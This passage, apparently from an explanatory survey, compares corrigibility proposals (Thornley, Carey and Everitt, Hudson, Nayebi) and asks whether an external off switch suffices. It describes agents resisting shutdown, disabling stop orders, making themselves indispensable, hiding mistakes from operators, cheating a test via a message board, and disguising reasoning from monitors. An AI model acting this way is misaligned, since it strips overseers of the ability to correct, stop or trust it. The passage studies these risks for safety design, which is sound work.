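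Thorstad objects that Thornley's rule can make an agent give up benefits. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button to extend a game from two steps to five, which lets it collect more coins. An agent that fully follows the rule will press the button only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown order as if it were certain, so the rule doesn't fully ensure corrigibility.

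Carey and Everitt set conditions on behaviour instead of designing a motive. Their example is a chatbot that wants to keep a user talking. It could manipulate the user into staying, or open a new window after being told to stop. They consider three conditions sufficient:

| Condition | Meaning | What crash-restart design offers |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The agent and its subagents shut down whenever a person asks | A forced stop, if it reaches every copy and subagent |
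| Vigilance | The person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping | Very little |
| Caution | Shutting the agent down does no harm on average | Safe states, short steps and saved progress |

They prove that if the obedience, vigilance and caution conditions all hold, the agent does the person no harm on average. The caution condition rules out an agent making itself so indispensable that even an attentive person won't switch it off. Crash-restart design can provide much of the obedience and caution without changing the agent's goal. To be vigilant, the person needs accurate information, much of which may come from the agent.

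Hudson's transformation converts almost any goal into a corrigible one. He first lets the agent refuse any update or shutdown without penalty, so it never has to take extra steps to prevent one. He then scores each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent picks the action with the highest score, without planning for its own later rewards. Suppose an agent has to reach a target but may receive a shutdown order on the way, and a detour would let it disable such orders. The scores might look like this, with a bonus of 0.1.

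| Action | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse any order | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept any order | 5 | 10.1 |
| Make the detour and refuse any order | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour and accept any order | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts an order if one comes. Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance up to the first order or update. However, it doesn't discourage the agent from blocking an order when doing so has no downside, so developers have to give every way of blocking at least a slight downside. In his experiments, the transformed goal worked in small grid worlds. When he put it in the prompts of language models, they disguised their reasoning from a monitor far less often.

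*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward can produce corrigible behaviour in every situation, and proposes five separate values in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Weights ensure that the higher values take priority. For example, with weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and a task worth between −1 and 1, an agent that acts without waiting for approval loses 14 points and can gain at most 13 from truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined, so it waits. The agent always waits when it can, which is a drawback for a company that wants it to work overnight, when there may be nobody to answer.

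Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that work over many steps and create subagents, and he bounds the chance of failure when training teaches the values only approximately. He also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good and that a beneficial one may resist control.

| Remedy | Does it cover subagents? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No | Compensation that stays accurate as the agent's prospects change |
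| Off-switch game | Only in some simple cases | An agent that wants what people want, and people who give good orders |
| Equal-length histories | Not by itself | Accepting some loss of performance |
| Carey and Everitt's conditions | Yes, by definition | A well-informed person who is always watching |
| Hudson's transformation | With an extension | A cost for every way of blocking an order |
| Nayebi's ranked values | Yes | Accurately learned values and a person who can answer |

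Most of the support for these remedies comes from proofs and small simulated worlds. Training shapes a language model's behaviour only indirectly, so a developer can't just write a ranked set of values into it, whereas an operator can already set up a supervisor on a separate machine.

### Whether an outside switch is enough

Some engineers would conclude that an agent doesn't need to be corrigible if its off switch is good enough. Thornley himself gives an example that supports this view. MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, can't prevent people from shutting it down, so whether it shuts down depends only on what those people want. Engineers can keep an agent in much the same position by putting the supervisor, the credentials and the stop orders beyond its reach. They don't have to know the agent's goals or give up any performance to change them.

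Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that would resist shutdown if it could. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. An agent with a motive to avoid shutdown will search for gaps in its restrictions, so the restrictions have to block every method it comes up with. OpenAI's agents found such a gap when they built their message board. They were trying to cheat on a test, but an agent trying to avoid shutdown could use the same abilities.

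An outside switch also needs somebody to use it. Even an agent that can't touch the switch can affect what the operator knows and wants. It might hide a mistake, argue that a stop would be dangerous, or take on so much of a company's work that nobody dares to turn it off. Good engineering can reduce the last danger by keeping the work recoverable, but it does much less about the first two, especially if the operator relies on the agent's own reports.

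The user may also have no access to the switch. Someone talking to a household robot, or to an assistant that runs in a company's data centre, may only be able to stop it by asking. The company can still cut the power, but it may not know that anything is wrong, so such products rely first on the model's willingness to stop and second on the company's switch.

Defenders of the switch can reply that nobody can count on corrigibility either. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will always remain corrigible after an attacker modifies it, although checks over a limited period are feasible. A developer who had trained an agent to accept shutdown would therefore still want a way to stop it by force.

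Whether an outside switch is enough to stop an agent depends on what the agent can access. If the invoice agent can only read invoices and request payments through the company's own program, the switch is probably enough, and the agent's preferences matter mainly for what it tells the clerk. An agent that can rent servers, create subagents and write the reports its operators read has far more ways around the switch. The switch would have to cover all of them, whereas a corrigible agent would help its operators find the ones they had missed.
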